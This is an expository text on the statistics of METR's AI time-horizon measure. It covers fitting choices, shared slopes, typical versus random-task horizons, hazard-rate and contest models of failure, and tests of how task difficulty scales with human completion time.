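In a March 2026 note for METR, the statistician Alexander Barry tested how much the horizons depend on the fitting procedure. The note begins by describing a mistake in METR's regression, which had included regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme parameter values. Here it penalised steep slopes, so every fitted curve was slightly too flat. METR corrected this on 3 March 2026, and the 50% horizons of recent AI models fell by up to 20%.

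Flattening a curve can lengthen or shorten the 50% horizon, depending on where the data are. For a strong AI model, nearly all the tasks are shorter than the horizon, so the data constrain the curve at high success rates. A flatter curve through those points reaches 50% at a longer task length. For a weak AI model, most tasks are longer than the horizon, and the same flattening shortens it. The penalty also generally lowered 80% horizons. Slopes and 80% horizons from before March 2026 should not be mixed with later ones.

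Even without the penalty, AI models' occasional failures on very easy tasks still flatten the curves. A failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% lowers the log-likelihood ten times as much as a failure on a task with a predicted rate of 50%. The regression therefore produces a flatter curve, which predicts a success rate below 99.9% on the easy tasks.

Barry demonstrated the effect by editing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. This made its record strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The slope in the formula had risen from about 0.6 to about 1. So a few failures on short tasks had been adding three hours to the 50% horizon.

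Barry then fitted about a dozen other curves to the same results. Some allowed for occasional failures on easy tasks by capping the chance of success at 99.5%. Others had a different shape, gave less weight to surprising results, or smoothed the success rates without assuming a formula. Among the reasonable methods, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Barry chose this AI model because it was closest to the limit of METR's tasks, where the assumptions matter most. The horizons of most other AI models varied less.

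The table gives approximate horizons for four of these methods, worked back from percentage changes in Barry's note.

| Curve fitted to Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, with its own slope | 12 hours | 1 hour 10 minutes | 10 |
| Logistic, with success capped at 99.5% | 11 hours | 1 hour 15 minutes | 9 |
| Weibull survival curve, from the statistics of lifetimes | 11 hours | 1 hour 10 minutes | 10 |
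| Logistic, with one slope for all AI models | 8 hours 20 minutes | 1 hour 35 minutes | 5 |

All of these lie well inside the bootstrap interval, and Barry considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to just over 7, a larger change than any in the table. Almost all of the drop came from the five RE-Bench tasks, at which the model was unusually good. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

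### One slope for all AI models

For the last row of the table, Barry replaced the separate slopes with a single β, the value that best fits all the AI models' results together. Barry got the idea from the regularization mistake. Pulling every slope towards zero made little sense, but pulling the slopes towards their average might reduce noise. As Barry increased the strength of this pull, predictions kept improving until all the slopes were the same.

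To test the predictions, Barry fitted the curve for each AI model and task family without that model's attempts at that family, then compared the curve's predictions with those attempts. Leaving out whole families matters because one crossword task would otherwise help predict another. The shared slope did best on both of Barry's measures of error. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison on 26 AI models and 228 tasks, and the shared slope beat separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures.

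This shows that METR has too little data to tell the slopes of different AI models apart reliably, so estimating each one separately adds more error than information. The true slopes may still differ. The shared slope also made the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 less sensitive to errors in the human times. When Barry adjusted for those errors, the horizon fell by 36% with the model's own slope but by only 6% with the shared one.

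Conversions nearly require a shared slope. Suppose an older AI model has a horizon of one hour and a slope of 1.0, and a newer one has a horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6. The newer model is ahead by 1.39 logits on four-hour tasks and by 0.83 on one-hour tasks, but it is behind on tasks shorter than about seven and a half minutes. Because the gap depends on task length, any conversion of the gain into Elo points would have to specify one. If both models had the same slope β, the gap would be β × ln 4 at every task length.

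### A typical task or a random one

Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI model. For example, GPT-5 always solved a third of the tasks that take people around two hours and never solved another third. Nguyen and Fithian find the same pattern across METR's data. If every attempt at tasks of a given length had the same chance of success, repeated attempts at a task would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases, but they do so in 83%.

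An "80% horizon" can therefore mean either of two task lengths. One is the length at which an AI model has an 80% chance of success on a typical task, meaning one of average difficulty for its length. The other is the length at which the model has an 80% chance of success on a task picked at random from all tasks of that length. Statisticians call this second version marginal.

Suppose an AI model has a four-hour horizon and a slope of 1.5 on tasks of comparable difficulty. At every length, a third of the tasks are of average difficulty, a third are three logits easier and a third are three logits harder. On four-hour tasks, the model succeeds on 50% of the average tasks, 95% of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones. Its overall success rate is 50%, so the two definitions agree. On 95-minute tasks, it succeeds on 80% of the average tasks, nearly all the easy ones and only 17% of the hard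 ones, for an overall rate of 65%. The easy tasks can't offset the hard ones because their success rate is already close to 100%. The overall rate reaches 80% only when tasks are as short as 36 minutes.

Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argued that METR overstated 80% horizons by roughly a factor of ten because it published the horizon for a typical task, when users need the horizon for a random one. Moss fitted a statistical model in which each task's difficulty has a part that rises with the logarithm of human time and a random part. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model gave an 80% horizon of 21.1 minutes on a typical task and 0.8 minutes on a random one. METR's figure at the time was 15 minutes.

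Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to the random-task definition. When METR fits its curve, the data near one hour include every attempt at every task of about that length, hard or easy. METR never calculates an average difficulty for each length, so it couldn't calculate a typical horizon. Barry agreed, adding that a statistical model with a separate difficulty for each task must average over those difficulties afterwards, whereas the slope of METR's regression already reflects that variation. Moss conceded that METR's figure was not the typical horizon, but still doubted that it was the random-task one, because METR does no explicit averaging.

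Kwa and Barry are right on this point. A regression of success on task length estimates the average success rate on a group of one-hour tasks without requiring the difficulty of each task. Nguyen and Fithian likewise define a horizon by the success rate on a task drawn at random from those of a given length. METR's figure is still an approximation, because an average of several logistic curves is not exactly logistic. In the example above, the 50% horizon is 6.6 times as long as the random-task 80% horizon. For this ratio, the formula gives a slope of 0.73, whereas the slope on tasks of comparable difficulty was 1.5.

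The size of the random-task horizon remains in dispute. Kwa compared figures for the newest AI model in Moss's original analysis, apparently Claude Opus 4.5. Moss's analysis put its horizon at about 110 minutes on a typical task and about 5 minutes on a random one, which is about an eighth of METR's 42 minutes. Barry had separately built a similar statistical model that also averaged over tasks, but its 80% horizons for leading AI models were about twice METR's.

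Barry suspects that the gap comes from tasks whose times METR had only estimated, because no human had completed them under timed conditions. If an expert guesses two hours for a task that takes six, the task will look unusually hard for its length. Moss's analysis treats such errors as real variation in difficulty, which lowers the random-task horizon, while Barry's uses only tasks with measured times to calculate the horizon. Moss found this explanation plausible. Barry recalls that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had measured times, so more timed attempts at long tasks would help resolve the question more than another reanalysis would.

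### Which slope and horizon to use

The 50% horizon is better than the 80% horizon for nearly every conversion. It depends less on the choice of curve, and the typical and random-task definitions give the same value for it if task difficulties are spread symmetrically around their average. Someone who needs an 80% horizon, perhaps to decide which jobs to delegate, should take it from a fit with a shared slope and allow for an error of at least a factor of two in either direction.

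The slope should also come from a shared fit, and from the same set of tasks as the horizons. For METR's set of 228 tasks, the ratio in Barry's shared fit implies a β of about 0.84. When only individual pairs of horizons are available, a slope from several AI models' pairs is safer than one from a single pair, especially if that pair belongs to the newest model. Claude Opus 4.6's pair alone would have given a β of 0.6.

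The units of the slope are easy to confuse. Nguyen and Fithian write the equation with base-2 logarithms, so their slope is the number of logits lost per doubling of human time, and a β of 0.84 becomes 0.58. Anyone who puts 0.58 into the formula without converting it will conclude that the 50% horizon is 11 times the 80% horizon, when it is about 5 times.

A less obvious mistake is to combine a slope from METR's regression with an ability gain measured question by question, as in the Rasch model or an Elo rating built from paired results on the same questions. METR's slope describes how the average success rate falls with task length across a mixture of hard and easy tasks, and is flatter than the slope for tasks of comparable difficulty. In the example with three groups of tasks, if the AI model gains one logit on every task, its 50% horizon grows by a factor of e^(1/1.5), or 1.9. Using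 the flatter slope of 0.73 gives a factor of 3.9, twice the true gain.

METR's regression slope is therefore right for converting a change in the average success rate on tasks of a given length into a change in horizon. Converting a gain in Elo points or fitted ability requires the steeper slope from a statistical model that gives each task its own difficulty, such as Moss's or Nguyen and Fithian's. If nobody has published that slope for the tasks, the regression slope still gives an upper limit on how much the horizon has grown.

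These values should all be refitted before they are applied to the longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November 2026. METR's older set had no task over 30 hours, so it contains no evidence about how quickly success rates fall beyond that length.

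## Why success falls with task length along an S-shaped curve

Anyone converting between measures can take the horizon slope β from METR's data without knowing what produces it. A mechanism that predicted the slope would be more useful, because it would also apply to longer tasks than METR used for the fit and would show whether doubling the horizon corresponds to the same number of logits at every success rate. Researchers have proposed two main mechanisms, that long tasks contain harder steps or that they contain more steps at which an AI model can fail.

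### A contest with the hardest step

Longer tasks are more likely to contain an especially hard step. In *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, Jacob Hilton therefore assumes that a task is exactly as hard as its hardest step. He models an attempt as a contest between two sets of random numbers drawn from the same distribution. The task gets n_T numbers, which stand for the difficulties of its steps, and the AI model gets n_M. The model completes the task if its highest number is higher than the task's highest.

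Each of the n_M + n_T numbers is equally likely to be the highest of all, so the AI model's chance of success is its share of the draws:

P = n_M / (n_M + n_T)

This is Zermelo's equation again, with the number of draws as the strength. The distribution of the random numbers makes no difference. Hilton then assumes that n_T is proportional to the human time t. The AI model's horizon h is the length at which the task draws as many numbers as the model does, which gives

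P = h / (h + t)

logit P = ln h − ln t

This is METR's equation with β equal to 1. Doubling the horizon doubles the odds of success on tasks of every length, so each doubling corresponds to a gain of 120 Elo points, the rating gap that gives odds of 2 to 1.

The curve is logistic because only the highest draws count. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) explain in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* that comparing the maximum of many draws generally leads to the Bradley–Terry equation, while comparing averages leads to Thurstone's normal curve. Averages would describe long tasks poorly, because adding more steps of the same kind makes a task harder without raising the average difficulty of its steps.

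Hilton tested the prediction by running METR's own fitting code, which gave these slopes for 14 AI models:

| AI model | β | AI model | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.71 | GPT-4o | 0.82 |
| o1 | 0.74 | o1-preview | 0.88 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 0.76 | GPT-4 (0125) | 0.92 |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 0.78 | GPT-3 (davinci-002) | 0.94 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.80 | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.95 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 0.80 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.01 |
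| GPT-4 (0314) | 0.81 | GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 1.13 |

The models' slopes average 0.86 and show no clear trend, even though their horizons grew from a few seconds for GPT-2 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The slope for the humans who attempted the tasks was only 0.56.

Hilton expected the slopes to fall a little short of 1 because measured human times are noisy. If METR records two hours for some tasks that really take one hour and others that take four, the success rate at "two hours" mixes easy and hard tasks, and the fitted curve is flatter than the true one. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Barry estimated that 80% of single timed attempts are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. By a rough calculation, noise of this size would reduce a true slope of 1 to a fitted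 slope of about 0.85 if every human time came from one attempt, and about 0.77 if every time were an estimate.

Noise alone could therefore explain slopes below 1. Differences in difficulty among tasks of equal length also flatten the curve, as do failures on very easy tasks and probably the regularization penalty that METR later removed. Because so many things can lower the slope, slopes below 1 are weak evidence for or against the contest model.

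Slopes above 1 are harder to explain away. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, found them for 15 of 32 AI models in METR's original data, but for only 1 of 20 in data from the enlarged task set. GPT-5's slope was 1.11 in the original data and 0.79 in the newer data. The slope changes too much between two versions of the same test to be a constant set by a simple mechanism. A slope (β) of 1 is a reasonable guess when nobody has fitted one, but a fitted slope is better.

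### The board game behind the contest model

Hilton took the idea from a study of Hex, a board game in which two players each try to connect their own pair of opposite sides. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks using AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns a game by playing against itself. Jones varied the board size and the computing power used in training, saved 2,800 snapshots of the networks, and had them play each other. Until play became nearly perfect, each tenfold increase in computing power added about 500 Elo points, and a player with twice its opponent's computing power won roughly two thirds of the games.

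Paul Christiano pointed out to Jones that a simpler game gives the same result. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computing power, and the highest number wins. A player with twice its opponent's computing power draws two thirds of the numbers and so wins two thirds of the time. Jones speculated that a Hex player might have a pool of strategies that grows with computing power, and that whoever picks the better strategy wins, but treated the match as a coincidence until someone could test other games.

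In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) tried other games. They described playing strength as computing power raised to some exponent, which must be exactly 1 if the random-number game is right. The exponent was 0.55 in both Connect Four and Pentago, so a player with twice the computing power of its opponent won only 59% of games. Even for Hex, they calculated an exponent of about 1.3 from Jones's results. This corresponds to winning about 70% of games, which Jones had rounded to two thirds.

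The same can happen with time horizons. If the number of draws grows as human time to the power 0.8, the contest still produces a logistic curve, but with a slope of 0.8. The contest therefore gives a reason to expect the logistic shape, but the slope depends on a further assumption about how the number of draws grows with time. The corresponding assumption failed in board games.

### A constant risk of failure

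The contest ignores failures on any step but the hardest. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, started from the opposite assumption, that a task is a series of steps and that failing any of them fails the task. Ord described this with a hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next minute of human time given no failure so far. If the hazard rate is constant, success decays like a radioactive element, and the 50% horizon h is the half-life:

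P = (½)^(t/h)

If an AI model is equally likely to fail at each step of a task, however many steps it has already completed, doubling the task's length squares its chance of success. A model with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task then has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. In the contest model the chance is 33%, because completing the first day's work shows that the AI model can handle fairly hard steps, and it fails on the second day only if that day includes a harder step than any on the first.

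Ord drew these curves over METR's plots for six AI models and judged that they fit about as well as METR's logistic curves, with one adjustable number instead of two. They did not fit the results for humans, who succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would reduce this to 6% at 12 hours, but the human success rate was still above 20%. This may be because humans are better at correcting their mistakes. Ord also suggested that the gap could arise because the human curve pools people of different ability, and the best of them account for most of the successes on long tasks.

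If the hazard rate were constant, conversions would be harder because doubling the horizon would no longer add a fixed number of logits. Success on tasks as long as the old horizon would rise from 50% to 71%, multiplying the odds by 2.4. The odds would grow by a factor of 2.1 on tasks a quarter as long, and by a factor of 5 on tasks four times as long. A doubling would still correspond to halving the hazard rate, but not to a single number of Elo points.

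In reply to Hilton, Ord agreed that the steps of a task probably differ in difficulty, but found it odd to compare only the highest numbers. Ord thought it more natural for the AI model to face the steps one after another, with a different chance of failing at each, but didn't know what curve this would produce.

### A risk that changes during the task

Gus Hamilton (2026) allowed the hazard rate to change by fitting Weibull curves. In terms of the 50% horizon, the curve is

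P = (½)^((t/h)^κ)

A κ (kappa) of 1 gives Ord's constant hazard. When κ is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on, so the longer an agent has gone without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every AI model, and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. For humans, κ was 0.37. More capable AI models had lower hazard rates overall, but not a lower κ.

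In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the constant hazard rate because κ was significantly below 1 for every AI model in these results. But the Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve each fitted better for seven AI models in Hamilton's comparison, and the two did about equally well when Barry tested them on task families left out of the fit.

The table compares the curves' predictions for an AI model with a 50% horizon of four hours. The Weibull row uses the κ of about 0.6 that Ord considered typical, and the last row uses the slope from Barry's shared fit.

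| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on 16-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 77 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 6% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 36 minutes | 12 seconds | 20% |
| Logistic, β = 1 | 60 minutes | 2.4 minutes | 20% |
| Logistic, β = 0.84 | 46 minutes | 1 minute | 24% |

The 80% horizons differ by a factor of about two, and the 99% horizons by a factor of 17. Ord compared the fitted Weibull and logistic curves directly and found that the 99% horizon was 20 times shorter with the Weibull curve. Hamilton estimates that telling such curves apart at very high reliability would take more than 10,000 tasks.

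In *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, Ududec reaches nearly the same curve from Ord's starting point. The chance of completing a task is the product of the chances of getting each step right, given that the earlier steps went well. Ududec assumes that the negative logarithm of this product grows as a power of the task's length, with separate adjustments for the AI model and the task. Apart from the task adjustment and some noise, this is the Weibull curve. METR's fit leaves similar errors within groups of AI models. Ududec's fit removes that pattern, but groups of tasks still share errors, which suggests that tasks differ in some way neither fit describes.

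### Why the curve alone cannot show a falling risk

A falling curve of this kind can also come from tasks whose risk never changes. Suppose that at every length, an AI model has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. It then succeeds on 45% of four-hour tasks and 25% of 16-hour tasks, and almost all the successes at 16 hours come from the easier half. Someone who assumed a single constant hazard and extrapolated from the four-hour result would expect only 4% at 16 hours, and might wrongly conclude that the model becomes more reliable as it works.

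Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao has since shown that any logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less can come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard. The same curve can also come from tasks whose hazard rises or, if the slope is below 1, from tasks whose hazard falls to some extent. These explanations predict identical curves, so more data of the same kind could not distinguish them. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant but differing hazards and fitted a Weibull curve to the results, the fit gave a κ of 0.53, lower than the 0.6 that Ord had found persuasive.

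Only a slope above 1 would exclude a hazard that is constant or falling on every task.

### What repeated runs add

Two attempts at the same task have its difficulty in common, so comparing them can separate differences between tasks from changes within a task. In Zhao's statistical model, the chance of success on a particular task is

p = exp(−Z × (t/s)^k)

where Z is the task's own level of risk, s sets the time scale, and k describes how risk changes with length. A k of 1 means a constant hazard, a higher k a rising one, and a lower k a falling one. If two runs are independent, they both succeed with probability p². Squaring p doubles the exponent, which has the same effect as making the task 2^(1/k) times as long. The curve for two successes is therefore the ordinary curve, shifted towards shorter tasks by that factor.

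An AI model with a four-hour horizon would succeed in both of two runs half the time on two-hour tasks if the hazard is constant. That task length would be about 2 hours 50 minutes if k is 2, and one hour if k is ½.

Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's repeated runs often agree, so the curves for one success and for two lie close together. For GPT-5, the horizon falls only from 121 minutes for one success to about 100 for two. Zhao used METR's original data to estimate 1/k for the five AI models with horizons of at least 100 minutes. The estimates range from 0.24 to 0.45, and all five 95% intervals lie below 1, the value for a constant hazard. This points to a rising hazard, whereas Hamilton and Ord inferred a falling one.

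The newer data are less clear. Nine of the ten leading AI models have intervals below 1, but none do when Zhao uses only tasks with timed human attempts. No interval in Zhao's main analyses lies entirely above 1, so the repeated runs don't support a falling hazard either.

The test assumes that runs of a given task are independent, that the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length, and that the overall curve is logistic. If runs shared failures, this would look like a rising hazard, so Zhao compared runs from different batches. All five intervals in the original data stayed below 1, but only three of the five available in the newer data did. A direct check found no sign of correlation within batches, though it would have detected a modest correlation of 0.1 at most 13% of the time.

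Interpreting k as something that happens during a task also requires assuming that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer one. METR's data can't be used to test this, because no task appears at two lengths. A high k could mean either that mistakes accumulate as an agent works or that, across tasks, difficulty for AI models grows faster than the time humans need. Zhao suggests cutting the same tasks off at several points and running each version repeatedly.

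A conversion doesn't depend on which of these explanations is right. Suppose a new AI model has half the old one's risk on every task, which would raise a 25% chance of success to 50%, and a 50% chance to 71%. In Zhao's statistical model, its horizon is 2^(1/k) times as long. The horizon therefore doubles if k is 1, but grows by only 41% if k is 2, and by about 21% with the estimate of k for GPT-5. The ordinary horizon curve could look the same in all three cases.

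## Checking that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time

METR's equation assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI models by the same amount, so going from one minute to two adds as many logits of difficulty as going from ten hours to twenty. If that is wrong, the number of Elo points per doubling depends on where the doubling starts.

METR's fit can't be used to test whether difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time, because it sets each task's difficulty equal to that logarithm. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounts for about 80% of the variation in tasks' average success rates (an R² of about 0.8). That is a strong relationship, but it could be just as strong if difficulty stayed flat over a long stretch in the middle of the range.

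### How to run the test

The test requires task difficulties that come from AI results alone. An evaluator can get them by fitting the Rasch model, or another model from item-response theory (a family of statistical models for tests), to the successes and failures of many AI models.

The evaluator then plots the difficulties against the logarithm of human time and fits a curve that can bend but never falls. This is usually a monotone spline, which joins short polynomial pieces smoothly. An AI model's 50% horizon is the human time at which this time-to-difficulty curve reaches the model's ability.

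If each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty, the curve will be close to a straight line, and a straight line will predict new tasks about as well as the curve does. The comparison has to use tasks left out of the fit, because a flexible curve nearly always matches the data it was fitted to better than a straight line does.

The curve is least reliable at its ends. If every AI model solves a task, or none does, the results put only an upper or lower limit on its difficulty.

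### A flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian ran this kind of test on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Their baseline was the logistic regression with one slope for all AI models, which makes the time-to-difficulty curve a straight line. They compared it with a model that replaces the line with a monotone spline, and with an item-response model. The item-response model uses the same kind of spline for the average difficulty at each length, but lets individual tasks and whole task families be harder or easier than average. It also accounts for the tendency of repeated runs of a task to agree, so eight runs of one task count for less than one run each of eight tasks.

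Kwa wrote in January 2026 that a monotone spline would be better than METR's logistic curve, but that METR had too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters. In the comparison of fitting methods for METR (2026), Barry then fitted a separate spline to each AI model's results, and these splines predicted results on unseen tasks less well than the logistic curve with a shared slope. Nguyen and Fithian dealt with the shortage of tasks by fitting one spline to all the AI models' results together.

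Their curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere, so on average a 30-minute task is only slightly harder for AI models than a 2-minute one.

To check the predictions, Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from a fit to the other four. They scored the predictions in four ways. The log score heavily penalises confident mistakes, and the Brier score is the average squared error. The other two scores test only the 50% and 80% horizons, with a penalty for each failure on a task shorter than the horizon and each success on a longer one. They calculated each score with three weightings of the tasks, and both flexible fits beat the straight line on all 12 resulting measures.

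Twelve wins out of twelve is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all the measures use the same results. For most AI models, the improvement is too small to distinguish from chance. Much of the overall improvement comes from six AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, where a flat stretch should matter most. For some of these, the corrected horizon falls outside METR's 95% interval. For the strongest AI models, the three fits are nearly identical.

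The cause of the flat stretch is uncertain. Just below it, METR's task set switches from SWAA to HCAST tasks. SWAA tasks, mostly 2 to 15 seconds long, call for a single answer, while HCAST tasks require an AI model to work through a computer's command line. Kwa and colleagues noticed that success rates drop abruptly between the two collections, and they had few tasks between 15 seconds and 4 minutes. Perhaps using the command line adds a fixed amount of difficulty to every HCAST task. Difficulty would then jump where the HCAST tasks begin, and a few more minutes of work would add little to it.

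Reading time could also change the slope of the curve. Kwa and colleagues reviewed 50 recordings of people at work and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If reading time varies from task to task for reasons unrelated to difficulty, human time becomes a poor guide to difficulty and the curve flattens. A constant reading time would make the curve steeper. For example, with four minutes of reading, tasks with one and eight minutes of real work take five and twelve minutes, so three doublings of work become only about one and a quarter doublings of measured time.

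Both explanations concern how METR built and timed its tasks, so other benchmarks may not have a flat stretch in the same place.

### One gain in ability, different multipliers

A simplified curve shows how an uneven rise in difficulty affects a conversion. Suppose that difficulty rises by 0.6 logits per doubling of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it rises by only 0.1 logits per doubling. An AI model then gains 0.6 logits of ability, or about 104 Elo points.

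| 50% horizon before | 50% horizon after | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 1 minute | 2 |
| 3 minutes | 41 minutes | 14 |
| 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2 |
| 4 hours | 8 hours | 2 |

The model that starts at 3 minutes reaches 30 minutes after gaining only 0.33 logits, and the remaining 0.27 logits take it to 41 minutes. The tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes requires 58 Elo points, compared with 346 for the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

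Fitting a straight line to this curve causes errors outside the flat stretch too. If the tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 2 seconds to 16 hours, the line's slope is 0.41 logits per doubling, because it averages the flat and steep parts. A gain of 0.6 logits would then appear to multiply every horizon by 2.8, which is far too small a factor for the AI model at 3 minutes and about 40% too large for the other three.

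Nguyen and Fithian's three fits agree closely for strong AI models, so the error for these models is probably smaller in METR's real data. Still, for AI models with horizons of several hours, it would be useful to check the slope from the full set of tasks against one fitted only to tasks over 30 minutes.

### Two plots for spotting uneven steps

Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing two diagnostic plots alongside time horizons. The first shows the time-to-difficulty curve over a scatter plot with one point per task. A band around the curve shows how much tasks of the same length typically differ in difficulty, and a dashed line shows how steep the curve would be if human time accounted for half of the variation in difficulty. Human time predicts difficulty well wherever the curve is at least as steep as the dashed line. Where the curve is flat and the points are widely scattered, either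 difficulty is hard to predict or human time is the wrong predictor.

Each point combines the AI results on a task with the difficulty that the fit predicts for a task of that length. When the results are uninformative, as when no AI model solves the task, the point lies close to the curve whether or not the curve is right.

The second plot has a line for each of seven task lengths (15 seconds, 1 minute, 4 minutes, 15 minutes, 1 hour, 4 hours and 16 hours). Each line shows the AI models' predicted success at that length, in logits, against their release dates. Each length is about four times the one before, so the lines should be evenly spaced if every doubling of task length adds the same difficulty. With the β of 0.84 from Barry's shared fit, they would be about 1.2 logits apart.

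In Nguyen and Fithian's version, the lines for 4 and 15 minutes are close together. An AI model whose horizon rises from 4 to 15 minutes has therefore improved much less, at every task length, than one whose horizon rises fourfold elsewhere. On the simplified curve, success on 3-minute tasks rises only from 50% to 58% when the horizon goes from 3 to 30 minutes. Success on 30-minute tasks rises from 50% to 88% when the horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

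The second plot is a valid check only if its predictions come from a flexible fit, because a logistic regression with a shared slope spaces the lines evenly whatever the data look like.

### METR's horizons behave like a measure of ability

Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's published horizons with the abilities from their item-response fit. They converted the abilities to minutes using the unit and zero point that gave the closest match, which was almost exact (R² = 0.996). The horizons from the same fit, which take the flat stretch into account, were visibly further from METR's figures.

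METR's straight line is wrong on the flat stretch, but it still places the AI models correctly relative to one another. Nguyen and Fithian's explanation is that an AI model's ability depends on its results on every task, while the flat stretch covers only about four of some fifteen doublings in human time. If the curve had been less straight, METR's horizons would have matched ability less closely.

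Doublings of METR's published horizons, including those between 2 and 30 minutes, are close to even steps in ability, so it is reasonable to convert them with a single constant per doubling. Converting the corrected horizons requires the curve. However, an AI model with a published horizon of ten minutes may not have a 50% success rate on ten-minute tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian would rather not call the published figure a time horizon if the curve really bends.

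Even with an R² of 0.996, individual predictions can also be wrong. If the horizons have a standard deviation of three doublings, the typical error is about a fifth of a doubling. An error of that size hardly matters when measuring several years of progress, but it could change the order of two AI models with similar horizons.

### A straight line across several benchmarks

Eight months earlier, Liu, Gala and colleagues had reported in *BRIDGE* (2026) that difficulty is linear in the logarithm of human time. They fitted the two-parameter model to five benchmarks at once: METR's original 170 tasks, SWE-bench Verified (500 real software issues), MLE-bench (machine learning competitions), GDPval (tasks from 44 occupations) and Cybench (security puzzles). They had results for 51% of the possible pairings of AI model and task.

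Liu and colleagues fitted the line using human times from METR's tasks only. It had an R² of 0.81, and each extra unit of difficulty went with 2.26 times as much human time. They then used the line to convert the difficulties of the tasks in the other four benchmarks into human times.

They give METR's tasks a discrimination of 3.92 and GDPval's 1.10, so one unit of ability adds nearly four logits on a typical METR task and about one on a typical GDPval task. Because their unit of difficulty is not a logit, the factor of 2.26 can't be used directly in a formula written in logits.

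Liu and colleagues checked the assigned times against two benchmarks that have some human timing data. SWE-bench Verified sorts its tasks into four time ranges, and the median assigned time rose from each range to the next. For Cybench, they excluded tasks that no AI model solved. Of the remaining assigned times, 92.3% were between half and twice the time that the first human solvers took, but the R² was only 0.45. The R² could be low because most of the tasks took people similar amounts of time, or because a few of the misses were very large. The method still did better than asking Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.2 to estimate the times from the task descriptions.

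Finally, Liu and colleagues took the most capable AI model from each two-month period and converted its ability into a time horizon in human time. This horizon doubled about every six months and reached roughly two hours by late 2025. This is close to METR's original doubling time of about seven months, but it isn't a fully independent confirmation, because they derived the hours from METR's human times using a line they assumed to be straight. They justified that assumption by arguing that AI capability grows exponentially, but the argument works only if horizons also grow exponentially, which is the trend they set out to reproduce.

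### Whether BRIDGE could have found the flat stretch

A high R² for a straight line is weak evidence against a local bend. Suppose the true curve is flat from 2 to 30 minutes and straight on either side, with tasks spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 2 seconds to 16 hours and no noise. A straight line fitted to those tasks would still have an R² of 0.94. An R² of 0.81 is therefore easily compatible with a flat stretch plus ordinary scatter.

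The other checks would have missed it too. The two shortest time ranges in SWE-bench Verified, under 15 minutes and 15 minutes to an hour, are too broad to show the shape of the curve between 2 and 30 minutes. Liu and colleagues also removed half of their results at random and found a rank correlation above 0.97 between the new difficulties and the old ones, but a rank correlation depends only on the order of the tasks, not the spacing between them.

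The bend could well have shown up in their data. They estimated the difficulties without using human times, as the test requires, and METR's tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were neither trivial nor hopeless for many of the 14 AI models with results on them. Fitting a spline to the same difficulties would take little extra work and would be a valuable check on Nguyen and Fithian, because it would involve a different statistical model and mix of AI models.

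Until somebody does this, Nguyen and Fithian's result is more reliable for METR's tasks because, unlike Liu and colleagues, they tested the straight line against an alternative. Their result also casts doubt on many of the times in *BRIDGE*. The most common assigned times on SWE-bench Verified and GDPval are between 4 and 15 minutes. If the curve is nearly flat in that range, a task assigned 8 minutes could just as well take a person 2 minutes or 30.

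### Beyond 30 hours

The longest of METR's 228 tasks takes humans 30 hours. Evidence is limited well below that length, because only 31 of the tasks take eight hours or more, up from 14 in the original set. Liu and colleagues assigned times of up to 64 hours to some SWE-bench Verified tasks, but they got the longest of these times by extending the straight line past METR's data, so those times are not evidence that the line continues.

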